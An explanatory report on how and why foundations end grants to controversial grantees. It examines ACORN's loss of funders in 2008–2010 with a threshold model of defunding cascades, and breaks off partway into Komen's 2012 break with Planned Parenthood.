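# Why foundations drop controversial grantees, and what AI safety funders can learn from it

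## How foundations fund organizations and how they stop

A private foundation is a charity that mainly gives grants to other organizations, called grantees. Its money usually comes from one person, family or company. Foundations routinely end grants because a project finishes or the money goes elsewhere. Sometimes they end one because the grantee has become controversial, for example after a newspaper exposes a scandal, a leader faces accusations, or politicians attack the foundation for its support. US foundations can usually stop funding a grantee without giving a reason, which leaves the grantee, its other funders and the public to guess. Funders of AI safety, the field that works to prevent serious harm from AI systems, have the same freedom.

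### Endowed foundations and fundraising charities

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) classifies every charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code as either a private foundation or a public charity. The IRS, in *EO operational requirements*, distinguishes them mainly by the level of public involvement. Public charities generally get more of their support from the general public or from government. A family or small group typically controls a private foundation, whose income comes from a few sources and from investments. Both types can have "foundation" in their names. The Gates Foundation is a private foundation, while the Make-A-Wish Foundation is a public charity, according to Foundation Source, a company that serves private foundations.

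Reputational risk is the chance that association with a grantee will lose the funder standing, allies or political safety, or take up staff time. What a funder can lose in a controversy depends on where its money comes from. Many private foundations are funded by an endowment, which is invested money whose returns pay for the grants. Bad press does not reduce such a foundation's budget for the next year, because it has no donating public to lose. A public charity that makes grants has to raise its money again each year, so donors and sponsors who object to one grantee can withdraw the income that pays for all of them.

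Endowed foundations seem to recognize their advantage. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies foundations, summarized survey findings in *New data reveals a sector in crisis but steadfastly mission focused*. Foundation leaders judged the current risk to their own institutions to be low, but knew that their grantees faced a very different reality. A foundation whose founder is alive and still adding money does depend on a donor, but only one.

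### Who decides

Inside Philanthropy's *How Do Foundations Make Grantmaking Decisions?* explains that the board of trustees bears final responsibility for grants, but the process below the board varies a great deal. Buchanan (2015), in *Four Questions about the Data on Foundation Boards*, discussed a survey of 64 private US foundations that each gave at least $10 million a year. At 59 percent of them, the board let staff approve grants below a certain size, with a median limit of $125,000. At the rest, the board approved every grant. The median board met four times a year, for four hours each time.

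Boards with so little time rarely study proposals. In the vast majority of foundations, according to the chapter "Writing the Funding Document" in *The Insider's Guide to Grantmaking*, the board reads a summary that makes the case for the grant. The summary is usually written by the lead program officer, the staff member who handles the request. Some funders go further and make relying on program officers a rule. Open Philanthropy, which later became a major funder of AI safety, required senior staff to understand and agree with the case for at least half of each officer's grantmaking, and accepted a looser standard for the rest.

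A grantee's funding can depend on one foundation employee. Many executives interviewed for GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013), a practical guide that draws mainly on European and US foundations, said that a program officer's departure was the main occasion for reviewing which grantees to stop funding. One grantee said, "You know you have to dread any change in staffing."

Donors also have a strong influence, especially in family foundations. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's *Trends 2025* (2024), a survey of several hundred US family foundations, 56 percent reported that the founding donor was still active, and 63 percent said they followed the donor's intent "very closely". The NonProfit Times reported that, at the large foundations in the 2015 survey, original donors sat on 22 percent of boards and their family members sat on 50 percent.

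A foundation's donor, board and staff may disagree about a controversial grantee. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Foundation Governance Today* (2026) reports survey responses from 227 foundations, nearly all given by their chief executives, in the fall of 2025. One in five said their board's tolerance for risk needed to change for the foundation to have greater impact. One leader described managing some colleagues who feared for themselves and others who refused to give in before anyone forced them to. When a foundation divided in this way drops a grantee, the reason may be that one group prevailed over the other.

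### From approval to renewal

The MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Application Process* describes a typical sequence. A program officer invites an organization to apply, and the organization submits a proposal with budgets and audited accounts. The officer then prepares an analysis for the foundation's leadership, and some proposals go on to the board. If the foundation approves the proposal, the grantee signs a grant agreement. At the Lilly Endowment, a private foundation in Indiana, proposals pass from a program director to the division's leadership, the corporate officers and the board, and the review can take three to six months.

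The grant agreement sets the amount, the purpose, the reports due and the end date. A restricted grant pays for one project, while the grantee may spend general operating support on anything within its mission. Under the Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions*, which cover project grants, each payment depends on the grantee's compliance, and a satisfactory progress report must show meaningful progress against agreed targets. Grants are often short. The Cooper Foundation, for example, makes most of its grants for one year.

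A foundation's obligation ends on the grant's end date, and any further money requires a new decision. Most funders decide to continue. *Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) used US tax forms from 2010 to 2019 to trace nearly a million grants to institutions in science and higher education. It found that 69 percent of funding relationships repeated one year later and 60 percent two years later, compared with 8 percent in a randomized network. The chance of another grant rose with the length of the relationship, exceeding 80 percent after two consecutive years and reaching nearly 90 percent after seven. Universities are unusually stable recipients, so these rates may overstate the chances of renewal for a small advocacy group.

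Grantees plan on such continuity, but they have no claim to it. In an agreement from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, the grantee acknowledges that the funder has made "no actual or implied promise" of money beyond the amounts already committed. Tax law limits what a private foundation may fund, but it does not oblige the foundation to keep funding a particular organization. OpenGrants' *How do foundation grants work?*, a commercial guide and not a legal authority, contrasts federal grants, which have published criteria and merit review, with foundation grants, where applicants usually have no appeal and the funder has no duty to explain its decision. A foundation that declines to renew a grant owes no reason because it has already met its obligations under the contract.

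### Four ways in which funding ends

In a **suspension**, the funder stops payments or new grants but may resume them. For example, if a housing charity finds money missing from its accounts, its funder might hold back the second of three payments until an audit is done and the charity has tightened its controls.

Under the MacArthur Foundation's *Grant Agreement Provisions*, when the foundation learns of an allegation of workplace misconduct, it may ask what policies the grantee had and how it responded. The foundation expressly does not try to establish whether the allegation is true. If it concludes that the protections or the investigation were inadequate, it may suspend payments until the grantee takes further steps, or terminate the grant "in extreme cases". The grantee first gets a chance to respond and propose a remedy. Suspending payments can also discourage grantees from being candid.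 A program manager told GrantCraft that funders ask grantees for honesty and then stop paying when they hear bad news.

**Termination** ends a grant early, on grounds set out in the grant agreement. For example, if a museum receives money for a science exhibit and spends it on old debts, the foundation can cancel the grant and demand the money back.

Grant agreements can give a foundation broad grounds for ending a grant. The Gates Foundation reserves the right to do so if it is not reasonably satisfied with progress, if the grantee's control or tax status changes, or if the grantee breaks the agreement. It may also end a grant over significant leadership changes or "other factors" that it reasonably believes may threaten the project. Unspent money generally returns to the foundation or goes to another purpose it directs or approves. The Council on Foundations' *Sample Grant Agreement*, a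 template for family foundations, gives even broader grounds. The foundation may stop payments or reclaim the grant if it decides, in its "sole discretion", that this is necessary to protect the grant's purpose or any of the foundation's other charitable activities. On a plain reading, a grantee that had broken no term could lose its money because its notoriety was hurting the foundation's work elsewhere.

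Foundations most often stop funding an organization through **non-renewal**, which means letting a grant run to its end and not making another. For instance, when a legal aid clinic's two-year grant ends in June, the foundation has paid the full amount. It thanks the clinic and doesn't invite a new proposal.

GrantCraft describes several cases in which one European foundation decided not to renew its grants to women's funds, which are organizations that make grants to women's groups. One fund was doing well, but the foundation had adopted a guideline of funding each grantee for no more than ten years. It began discussing the end of funding two years ahead, paid for computer equipment, and helped the fund earn income by training other organizations. Two other funds were performing badly, and the foundation sent them eight pages of detailed criticism when their grants had six months left. One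 fund's board fixed many of the problems and won its funding back, and the other fund campaigned successfully for new donors.

**Exit from a field** ends support for a whole area of work. If a foundation that funds eight ocean conservation groups switches to funding schools, all eight lose its support, however well they have performed.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Ending*, a set of guiding questions for staff on withdrawing funding, provides for about a year's notice where the loss of funding would not be catastrophic, two or three years where an exit plan has to limit harm to grantees, and two to five years for a final "legacy" phase. Staff must also assess how leaving would affect the foundation's own reputation, which can suffer whether it leaves or stays. Some funders make a tie-off grant, a last grant to help a grantee through the loss of funding.

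"Funder exit" here means any lasting withdrawal from one grantee or a whole field. A suspension becomes an exit if the funder never lifts it.

### Four causes of exit

The way a funder ends its support is weak evidence of why it did so. A funder may stop because of something the grantee did, such as missing its targets or misusing money. It may stop because of an accusation against the grantee or because of what the grantee stands for, with no finding that the grantee did anything wrong. It may be under outside pressure itself, from a lawsuit, a boycott or a hostile official. Or its own plans may have changed, as in a strategy reset, where a funder revises its priorities and ends grants for reasons unrelated to the grantees' conduct.

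GrantCraft's list of the usual reasons for exit includes poor performance, fraud, goals already achieved, a fall in income and new strategic interests, but not public accusations or political pressure on the funder. More recent American material covers both. MacArthur's agreement requires a grantee to report any legal claim of harassment, financial impropriety or breach of duty by its leaders, whatever its merits. Chief executives told the Center for Effective Philanthropy that they were trying to get board and staff to agree on limiting the foundation's exposure to "lawsuits and government intervention". A change of plan can also begin inside a donor family. In the National Center for Family Philanthropy's survey, 16 percent of foundations reported conflict between generations over social, political or religious views, twice the earlier share.

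Outsiders have trouble telling these causes apart, partly because a grant may end for more than one reason. A program manager at a human rights funder told GrantCraft that everyone would probably have to cut their portfolios by a quarter, and that the manager could meet the target by phasing out every grant with performance problems. The shortage of money was the reason for cutting grants, and performance was the basis for choosing which ones. A grantee told only about its performance would not know about the shortage.

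The stated reason can also come after the decision. An evaluator told GrantCraft about a review done only to satisfy procedure, because the exit "was a fact already". Boards have reasons to be discreet even when they are being generous. One chief executive said that the board was raising its spending significantly but might not want to connect the increase publicly with the political situation. For a funder under attack, saying "our strategy has changed" is a convenient way to avoid accusing anyone or telling the attackers that they succeeded.

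The timing and scope of a funding cut are often better evidence of the reason for it than the foundation's announcement. A change of strategy is an unlikely explanation if a foundation drops one grantee a week after a scandal and keeps funding similar groups. It is far more plausible if the foundation closes a whole program on a schedule it published before the trouble began. It is harder to tell whether a foundation acted because of the accusation itself or because of pressure from critics, since critics usually press the funder about the same thing they accuse the grantee of.

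Exits can also form a defunding cascade, in which earlier ones help cause later ones. Funders may learn of an exit through their own grant agreements, as MacArthur does by requiring grantees to report promptly when another significant funder stops its support. The remaining funders may then worry more about whether the grantee can survive than about the original complaint.

### Donor-centered and trust-based grantmaking

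In donor-centered grantmaking, the donor's aims, judgment and comfort determine what the foundation funds and for how long. On this view, a donor who no longer wants to be associated with a grantee has enough reason to stop funding it.

Trust-based grantmaking favors multi-year unrestricted support and light reporting. The funder chooses an organization carefully, then defers to its judgment on how best to use the money.

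Foundations do not fit neatly into these two categories. The National Center for Family Philanthropy sees a shift among family foundations from a "donor-centric" to a "community-centric" outlook, and more of them now say that the needs of grantseekers guide their giving. Yet the share that provide general operating support fell from 83 percent in its 2015 study to 66 percent in its 2025 study. Trust-based funders also keep the right to stop funding a grantee. In one award letter, the General Service Foundation gives unrestricted money and asks for a phone call with the program officer, but says only that it is "happy to consider" the organization for another grant.

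## ACORN, 2008–2010: funders leave one after another

The Association of Community Organizations for Reform Now (ACORN) was a national network that organized low-income Americans. By October 2009, at least six private funders had withdrawn and Congress had voted to cut off its federal money. ACORN closed in 2010. The dates and the funders' own statements only partly fit news reports that described funders fleeing a scandal one after another, which is how a defunding cascade would look from outside.

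### A network of dues, grants and federal money

Wade Rathke founded ACORN in Arkansas in 1970. Its members campaigned through local chapters for higher minimum wages, affordable housing and fairer lending. *ACORN Under The Microscope*, a sympathetic article by Dreier and Atlas from July 2008, reported chapters in 103 cities, more than 1,000 employees and nearly 500,000 dues-paying families. ACORN also ran voter registration drives, and estimated that it signed up more than 2 million new voters between 2003 and 2008 (*Local Affiliates Seek to Rise From the Ruins of a Besieged Community-Organizing*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2010). Its work made enemies among lenders, employers and conservative politicians well before any scandal.

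Figures for ACORN's budget differ because the network contained many legally separate organizations. Dreier and Atlas put the whole network's budget at over $100 million a year. An ACORN official told the Washington Post in October 2009 that the budget was $25 million, with about 10 percent from federal grants and the rest from foundations, dues and donations (quoted in *ACORN now losing private foundation grants*, 2009, on the conservative blog Hot Air). *ACORN* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), traced more than $48 million in federal awards over five years, or almost $10 million a year, mostly for housing. GAO counted every organization with a sign of a link to ACORN, such as a shared address or bank account.

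Some of ACORN's private funders were not on the left. According to Truthdig's *ACORN’s Money Tree Has Many Branches*, JPMorgan Chase's foundation gave $2.4 million to ACORN Housing, the network's housing arm, and the Gates Foundation gave $1.4 million for an education campaign. The Charles Stewart Mott Foundation gave $1.8 million to an ACORN-affiliated training and research institute.

### The concealed theft

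In 1999 and 2000, Dale Rathke, the brother of ACORN's founder, Wade Rathke, embezzled $948,507.50 from ACORN and its affiliates. He worked at Citizens Consulting, the affiliate that kept the network's books. Pablo Eisenberg, a scholar of philanthropy at Georgetown University, interviewed more than a dozen insiders for his Chronicle of Philanthropy column *After an Embezzlement, an Advocacy Group Seeks to Regain Trust* (2008). They told him that Wade Rathke informed a council of ten senior organizers and asked them to keep quiet, because the news could destroy ACORN. The organizers agreed, and nobody told the board or the police.

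The Rathke family promised to repay $30,000 a year, and Citizens Consulting recorded the debt as a loan to an officer. Dale Rathke left the bookkeeping affiliate in 2001, but ACORN employed him at its headquarters for $38,000 a year until 2008.

A whistle-blower told a foundation leader about the theft in May 2008, according to a New York Times report quoted in Atlantic Yards Report's *An open letter to the NYT Public Editor* (2009). ACORN disclosed the theft on June 2. The board then forced out Wade Rathke, dismissed his brother, and made Bertha Lewis, the head of ACORN's New York chapter, interim leader.

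ACORN also kept the rescue that followed secret, announcing that an anonymous supporter had covered the debt. A New York Times article reposted in ACORN Organizers' *ACORN News- WHistle Blowers say COVER UP CONTINUES AT THE TOP!* (2008) identified the supporter as Drummond Pike, chief executive of the Tides Foundation, whose board included Wade Rathke. Tides said none of its own money was involved. When three contributors asked to see the agreement, ACORN told them they would first have to pledge confidentiality, and they refused.

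Soon afterwards, as foundations held back, ACORN accepted a $1 million loan and $500,000 in grants from Forest City Ratner, a property developer, which helped replace the foundations' money. The company benefited from ACORN's political support, as New York ACORN was already committed to backing the developer's disputed Atlantic Yards project in Brooklyn. Atlantic Yards Report, a blog critical of the project, cited evidence that ACORN's leaders signed the loan before they polled the board.

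### Who left, and when

Within weeks of the disclosure, the Catholic Campaign for Human Development, the US bishops' anti-poverty program, suspended every grant it had approved for ACORN affiliates and hired forensic accountants. It had given ACORN projects more than $7.3 million over ten years, as Sadowski reported in *CCHD ends funding to ACORN over financial irregularities*.

In November 2008 Bishop Roger Morin, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Campaign, told his fellow bishops what the accountants had found so far. The Archdiocese of Baltimore's *CCHD had cut funds to ACORN before campaign* reports that the stolen money did not include church funds, and that the Campaign's grants had reached the local programs they were meant for. But the subcommittee had just voted unanimously to make the cut-off permanent, without waiting for the accountants to finish. Morin explained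 that ACORN was too complex for the Campaign to be sure of vetting every affiliate.

By then other allegations had reinforced the Campaign's decision to leave, which the theft had prompted. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' *ACORN* (2009) attributes the June suspension to questions about financial management and accountability, and the November vote partly to questions about political partisanship. Some ACORN canvassers had submitted voter registration forms in false names, and during the 2008 presidential race conservatives accused the organization of fraud. Morin's report, quoted in Catholic Online's *Not Only ACORN* (2009), said that none of the Campaign's money had funded those activities, because the Campaign had already stopped its payments.

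The other large exits became widely known only in October 2009, when the Washington Post reported that five funders had stopped supporting ACORN "over the past year and a half". Blogs including Hot Air and Common Sense Times (*Embattled ACORN Losing Private Funding*, 2009) quoted the article at length. The Post gave dates for two of the five exits. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Scandals Prompt Foundations to Withdraw Money From Acorn* (2009) adds the reasons three of the funders gave National Public Radio.

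The article appeared weeks after the scandal that most people remember ACORN for. In September 2009 two conservative activists released hidden-camera videos in which they posed as a pimp and a prostitute, and ACORN employees appeared to advise them on evading taxes and running a brothel. The Census Bureau cut ties with ACORN on September 11. Three days later the Senate voted to block housing grants to the group (Halbur 2009, *Senate Blocks Funds to ACORN*). Congress then barred ACORN from federal money in a stopgap spending law and three later appropriations acts (House Oversight Committee Republicans 2012).

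| Date | Event | Reason given | Before the videos? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2, 2008 | ACORN discloses the embezzlement | | Yes | Sadowski |
| June 2008 | Catholic Campaign suspends $1.13 million for 40 affiliates | Financial management, transparency, accountability | Yes | United States Conference of Catholic Bishops; Sadowski |
| June 2008 | Needmor Fund suspends grants; resumes in September 2008 | The embezzlement; then ACORN's corrective action | Yes | Common Sense Times; The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
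| About October 2008 | Ford Foundation suspends funding | Inadequate financial controls and procedures | Yes | Hot Air |
| November 8–9, 2008 | Catholic Campaign makes its cut-off permanent | Lack of financial transparency, performance, possible partisanship | Yes | United States Conference of Catholic Bishops |
| Early 2009 | Annie E. Casey Foundation stops making grants | None reported; satisfied with how ACORN used the money | Yes | Hot Air |
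| Unknown, by October 2009 | Mott Foundation suspends or ends grants | Fiscal responsibility and management structure | Unknown | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| Unknown, by October 2009 | Marguerite Casey Foundation suspends or ends grants | Fiscal responsibility and management structure | Unknown | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| Unknown, by October 2009 | Bank of America stops funding | None reported | Unknown | Hot Air |
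| September 2009 | Activists release the hidden-camera videos | | | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
| From September 2009 | Congress votes to block federal funding | The videos and earlier allegations | No | Halbur; House Oversight Committee Republicans |

At least three of the six private funders that left for good had therefore stopped paying before the videos came out. News reports at the time obscured this. The Chronicle reported that Ford, Mott and Marguerite Casey had suspended grants "in the wake of the video scandal", though Ford said it had suspended its grants about a year earlier. The Chronicle also listed Annie E. Casey among the funders that the scandals drove away, but corrected the item after the foundation objected.

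Some former funders had left ACORN for reasons unrelated to scandal. In 2009, NewsBusters, a conservative media-watch site, asked several funders about ACORN. A spokesman for the Edna McConnell Clark Foundation said its old grants were part of a strategy that no longer existed, so its departure counts as a strategy reset. The Robin Hood Foundation's grant was due to end that October, and the foundation was deciding whether to renew it "in light of recent allegations". If it had let the grant lapse, ACORN would have lost a funder because of the scandal without anyone canceling a grant.

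### The funders that paused or stayed

The Needmor Fund, a family foundation in Toledo, Ohio, gave ACORN affiliates about $150,000 a year. It stopped when the embezzlement came out and started again once ACORN had taken corrective action.

Needmor resumed its grants to ACORN in September 2008, a year before the videos and at about the time that Ford was leaving. Eisenberg's column of October 2, 2008, already mentions a September vote by Needmor's executive committee to continue supporting ACORN, and Needmor's director later told the Chronicle that the suspension had lasted four months in 2008. The Post wrote in October 2009 that Needmor had suspended grants in June 2008 and resumed them "in September", without giving the year. Cohen (2009), summarizing the article for Nonprofit Quarterly, mistakenly took this to mean September 2009.

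Instead of leaving, a funder can suspend its funding, as Needmor did, find out what the grantee is doing about the problem, and decide again within months. Needmor returned because it judged that ACORN had changed, whereas the breast cancer charity Susan G. Komen reversed its break with Planned Parenthood in 2012 after three days of public protest.

Two other funders stayed after the videos. A Washington, DC, education collaborative said it would not change the terms of a $50,000 grant it had made that summer, according to the Post article as quoted by Atlantic Yards Report (2009). National Public Radio reported that the California Endowment, a health foundation, was about to approve a new $500,000 grant. It is unclear whether the national organization received that money, but the endowment helped fund ACORN's successor in California.

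### What the investigations found

ACORN hired Scott Harshbarger, a former attorney general of Massachusetts, to examine the videos and the organization. His law firm, Proskauer, summarized the results in *Independent ACORN Report Says Lax Governance Rapid Growth Set Stage for Video* (2009). Harshbarger found no pattern of intentional illegal conduct by staff. He attributed the behavior in the videos to long-standing failures of training, procedure and supervision, which he blamed on the founder and other leaders who had put growth ahead of governance.

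Harshbarger made nine recommendations, including that ACORN reduce its many interconnected entities to two national organizations with independent board members, hire a finance chief and internal auditors, appoint an ethics officer or inspector general, and require every affiliate to submit to audits. He also recommended that it return to organizing and leave services such as tax advice to others.

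The review's independence was open to question. In *Shocking?*, a 2009 press release from the House Oversight Committee, Representative Darrell Issa objected that ACORN had paid for a report that cleared it. Nonprofit Quarterly's *An Independent Governance Assessment of ACORN* praised Harshbarger's directness but disclosed that he had served on the magazine's board. Still, his criticism of ACORN's management is hard to dismiss as a favor to a client.

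Officials with no tie to ACORN later reached similar conclusions about the videos. The Brooklyn district attorney closed his inquiry in March 2010 without finding a crime by ACORN's employees there. In April, California's attorney general, Jerry Brown, reported that the unedited California footage showed poor judgment and highly inappropriate behavior by some employees, but no crime he could prosecute. He also criticized the activists for selective editing. By then ACORN had already announced it would close.

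GAO examined different accusations, counting 22 federal investigations and cases concerning elections and wages, most of which ended without prosecution. In one, eight defendants pleaded guilty to voter registration fraud. Another ended in a civil penalty from the Federal Election Commission. GAO also found that federal agencies' routine grant monitoring had generally missed the poor record-keeping that auditors later uncovered. A private foundation that relied on progress reports would probably have missed it too.

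ACORN challenged the funding ban in court. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish a named person or group by statute without a trial, and a federal trial judge ruled, most recently in March 2010, that the ban violated this rule. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed that ruling in *ACORN v. United States* in August 2010, holding that withholding public money in this way was not punishment. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011.

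### Closure and the successor groups

ACORN was shrinking before the videos. It had closed 40 percent of its offices in two years, which its spokesman blamed mainly on the recession, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Acorn Scales Back Operations Amid Recession and Scandals* (2009). The videos then caused its finances to plunge within days, according to MPR News' *ACORN disbanding because of money woes, scandal* (2010). Private donors withheld money and large chapters split off. In March 2010 ACORN said it would close its field offices, and it filed for bankruptcy that November.

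About half of the state affiliates tried to reorganize under new names. The California group became the Alliance of Californians for Community Empowerment. It added board members with legal and accounting expertise, gave up direct services, and received nearly $1 million from four California foundations within a few months. The Texas group restarted with 12 employees, down from 25, and worked out of a union hall. Needmor supported the Texas group and another in Florida.

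Critics called the new groups ACORN under another name, and there was some continuity. Atlantic Yards Report's *New York ACORN relaunches in same* (2010) noted that New York Communities for Change had the same Brooklyn address and fax number as its predecessor. But a separate legal body with its own board removed one of Morin's difficulties, because funders could examine a local group without vouching for the national one. The large national foundations had still not funded the California group by April 2010. Ford said it had received no requests from former affiliates but would consider groups that met its standards for finances, governance and ethics.

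### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the American sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how one person's action can set off many others. His main example was a riot, which each person joins once enough others have joined. A funder's threshold is the number of other funders that must leave a grantee before that funder leaves too. A funder with a threshold of 0 will leave even if no others have, while one with a threshold of 3 will stay until three others have left.

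Suppose a charity has ten funders with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The funder with threshold 0 leaves first. One funder has now left, so the funder with threshold 1 leaves too. Two have now left, so the funder with threshold 2 leaves, and so on until all ten are gone.

If the second funder's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and nothing else changes, the funder with threshold 0 still leaves, but the other nine stay because each needs to see at least two exits before leaving. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6.

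Both results follow from the same rule. Let *N(k)* be the number of funders with a threshold of *k* or less. Once *k* funders have left, *N(k)* funders have reached their thresholds. Exits continue as long as *N(k)* is larger than *k*, and stop at the first *k* where they are equal. In the original group, *N(0)* = 1, *N(1)* = 2, and so on up to *N(9)* = 10, so exits stop only after ten funders have left. In the altered group, *N(0)* = 1 and *N(1)* = 1, so exits stop after one.

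So the number of funders who leave is a poor measure of how badly a grantee behaved. Two charities with almost identical funders could commit the same offense, and one could lose all of its funders while the other lost only a tenth.

In the model, suspend-and-resume might help if other funders can tell that the suspension is temporary. Suppose the second funder in the original group announces a suspension with conditions for returning. If the others don't count this as an exit, the third funder still sees only one departure, so it stays, and so does everyone after it. If they do count it as an exit, they all leave, and the second funder may find no organization to come back to.

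The model gives every exit the same weight, though losing Ford would alarm other funders more than losing a small family fund. It also assumes that funders know who has left, but in ACORN's case much of that information became public late.

### Did ACORN's funders follow one another?

All ten funders in the example could also leave without influencing each other. If the news is bad enough to lower every threshold to 0, each funder leaves regardless of what the others do. A cascade and a shared reaction to the same news can therefore have the same outcome, and only the timing of the exits and the funders' reasons can help tell them apart.

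The Catholic Campaign and Needmor seem to have acted independently when they stopped funding ACORN in June 2008. Both stopped in the month the theft was disclosed, and both cited it. No general withdrawal followed immediately. In July, Dreier and Atlas wrote that foundations were willing to continue with more scrutiny of ACORN's finances, although Atlas was a supporter and was writing a book about the organization. Needmor returned in September, and Eisenberg expected many donors to do the same.

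Ford suspended funding about four months after the disclosure, so it had time to notice what other funders had done. But new information about ACORN also emerged in those months, including the secret purchase of the debt and the accusations over voter registration. Two board members were suing the organization, alleging that it was destroying financial documents. This news could explain Ford's stated concern about financial controls even if other funders' decisions had no influence on it.

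The Annie E. Casey Foundation is more likely to have been influenced by other funders' exits. It left in early 2009, when there was no comparable new revelation, and it had no complaint about how ACORN had used its grants, which averaged $270,000 a year. It may have worried about being associated with ACORN, or it may have been short of money, since the financial crisis had just reduced endowments across the country. The foundation did not say which in its published statements.

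The one documented case of a funder waiting for another involves public money. NeighborWorks America, which Congress had chosen to distribute funds for foreclosure counseling, left ACORN Housing out of a $44 million round in the fall of 2009. ACORN had been its fourth-largest recipient the year before. A spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Cohen summarized, that NeighborWorks had withheld its decision while it worked out what the votes in Congress meant. The cut-off by Congress helped cause the one by NeighborWorks through a legal restriction, not by changing how NeighborWorks saw the grantee.

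Private funders had ways to influence one another. Foundation executives learned through personal connections that Pike had bought the debt, well before the press named him. News coverage may have added to this influence by combining five exits, spread over as much as eighteen months, into one story. A funder still undecided in October 2009 would have learned of all five at once, when ACORN's reputation was at its worst.

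The early exits can therefore be explained by funders reacting to the same news. It is plausible that some private funders left later because others had, but no funder is on record as saying so, and a foundation would have little reason to admit it. It could help to know when Mott, Marguerite Casey and Bank of America left, but those dates are missing. The case that funders influenced each other would be much stronger if these three left in the months after Ford, without fresh news to prompt them. If they left in the weeks after the videos, the videos would be enough to explain their exits.

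### Did the funders abandon a group that was reforming?

Eisenberg thought they did. "They were cowardly and they backed away at just the wrong time," he told the Chronicle after ACORN announced its closure. In his 2008 column he had condemned the concealment and the founder's control over the organization, but also listed what the new leaders were doing about it. They had hired one law firm to investigate the theft, another to review the corporate structure, and accountants to design financial controls, and they planned to change auditors. Harshbarger's firm later wrote that the videos appeared just as this overhaul was nearing completion. In Eisenberg's view, the funders demanded reform and then withdrew the money needed to carry it out.

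The first argument in the funders' defense is that ACORN's leaders hid the theft. The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-ACORN officer embezzled* reports that neither the full board nor most of the staff knew of it until a donor revealed it. For eight years, ACORN's books disguised the theft as a loan, misleading any foundation that relied on them. When a single leader is accused of misconduct, as at the Humane Society in 2018, a funder can hope removing the leader will solve the problem. But at ACORN, ten senior organizers had kept the secret, and several of them still ran the organization. Its handling of Pike's rescue gave funders little reason to think its habits had changed.

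ACORN's financial controls also remained weak. In December 2009, a year and a half after the disclosure, Harshbarger was still telling ACORN to hire a finance chief and auditors, and to hold its affiliates to common standards. A foundation that had left over these controls could read his report as proof that it had been right to leave.

The funders' case for leaving is strongest for the summer and fall of 2008, when they could not know how much else ACORN was hiding. Their case for dropping the local affiliates is weaker. The Catholic Campaign's accountants had found that its money reached the right programs, but 40 local groups still lost their grants because of a theft at the national level. Separating good affiliates from bad would have been slow because they lacked charitable status of their own, though Needmor did it on a small scale.

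Eisenberg's charge is stronger for the period after December 2009. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that many longtime funders never returned despite the Harshbarger review, and argued that they could have offered to come back if ACORN published a strong plan to carry out the review's recommendations. The magazine also faulted ACORN for not promptly saying which recommendations it would adopt and by when. A foundation would have risked little by offering to return on that condition, because it would have owed nothing unless ACORN met it.

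It might not have saved the national organization. Atlas believed that ACORN would have recovered from the embezzlement if the videos had never appeared, but by the winter of 2009 its largest chapters were already leaving. Needmor's support, at about $150,000 a year, was far too small to replace what others had withdrawn. A conditional offer from Ford or Marguerite Casey would have mattered more, both for the money and as a signal to other funders. It would have done the most good in the fall of 2008, while ACORN still had a working national network to reform.

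## Komen and Planned Parenthood, 2012: an exit reversed in three days

Unlike ACORN, which never recovered from losing its funders, Planned Parenthood raised more money after one funder broke with it than it had stood to lose. Planned Parenthood is a national federation of health centers that provide contraception, cancer screening and, in some places, abortion. Susan G. Komen for the Cure, the largest breast cancer charity in the United States, had funded breast exams at some of these centers since 2005. On January 31, 2012, the Associated Press reported that Komen would make no new grants to Planned Parenthood. Three days later Komen apologized and dropped the ban.

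Komen is a public charity. Its main source of revenue is the Race for the Cure, a series of charity runs in more than 130 cities, according to its *Consolidated Financial Statements and Supplementary Information*. About 120 local affiliates spent up to 75 percent of their net proceeds on breast health projects in their own communities, and the rest paid for research and national grants.

### The rule and the inquiry

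The grants were small for both sides. In 2011 they totaled $680,000 (Crary, 2012, *Komen drops plans to cut Planned Parenthood grants*), less than 0.2 percent of Komen's revenue. Nineteen Planned Parenthood centers shared the money, an average of about $36,000 each (Christian Science Monitor, *Susan G. Komen Foundation relents*). Over the years the grants had paid for some 170,000 breast exams and 6,400 mammogram referrals (Los Angeles Times, 2012).

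In December 2011, Komen's board decided to end the grants, according to a Jeffrey Goldberg article in The Atlantic quoted in Mother Jones' *Fallout Over Komen’s Planned Parenthood Decision* (2012). Komen cited a new policy against funding any group under investigation by local, state or federal authorities, as Democracy Now! reported in *After Right-Wing Campaign, Leading Breast Cancer Charity Komen Drops Funding* (2012). Planned Parenthood fell under the policy because Representative Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, was investigating whether it had used federal money for abortions, which it denied. Crary wrote that Stearns had begun his inquiry at the urging of anti-abortion groups.

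Komen told local Planned Parenthood programs that they could not apply for new grants once their existing agreements ended. It did not cancel any grants, so this was non-renewal, announced in advance and applied to the whole federation at once.

### Was the rule written for Planned Parenthood?

Several Komen insiders told reporters that the decision to drop Planned Parenthood came before the rule. Goldberg's sources said Komen's leaders had for some time considered ending the grants and saw the Stearns inquiry as an opportunity, according to Talking Points Memo's *Top Komen Health Official Resigned Over Planned Parenthood Decision* (2012). One source in Goldberg's article, quoted by Daily Kos, called the rule an "excuse" and said the board would otherwise have found another. Three sources told Goldberg that Mollie Williams, Komen's top public health official, had resigned in protest. Williams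 would not discuss the matter, but said it would be a mistake for any organization to bow to political pressure.

The Huffington Post attributed the rule to Karen Handel, who became Komen's vice president for public policy in 2011 after campaigning for governor of Georgia as an opponent of abortion. Facing South's *Komen VP who opposed Planned Parenthood a longtime foe of voting rights* (2012) reprinted an email in which an anonymous insider wrote that Handel had devised the rule herself so that Komen could defund Planned Parenthood without seeming political. Fortune (2017) notes that the Huffington Post relied on internal emails and this one insider.

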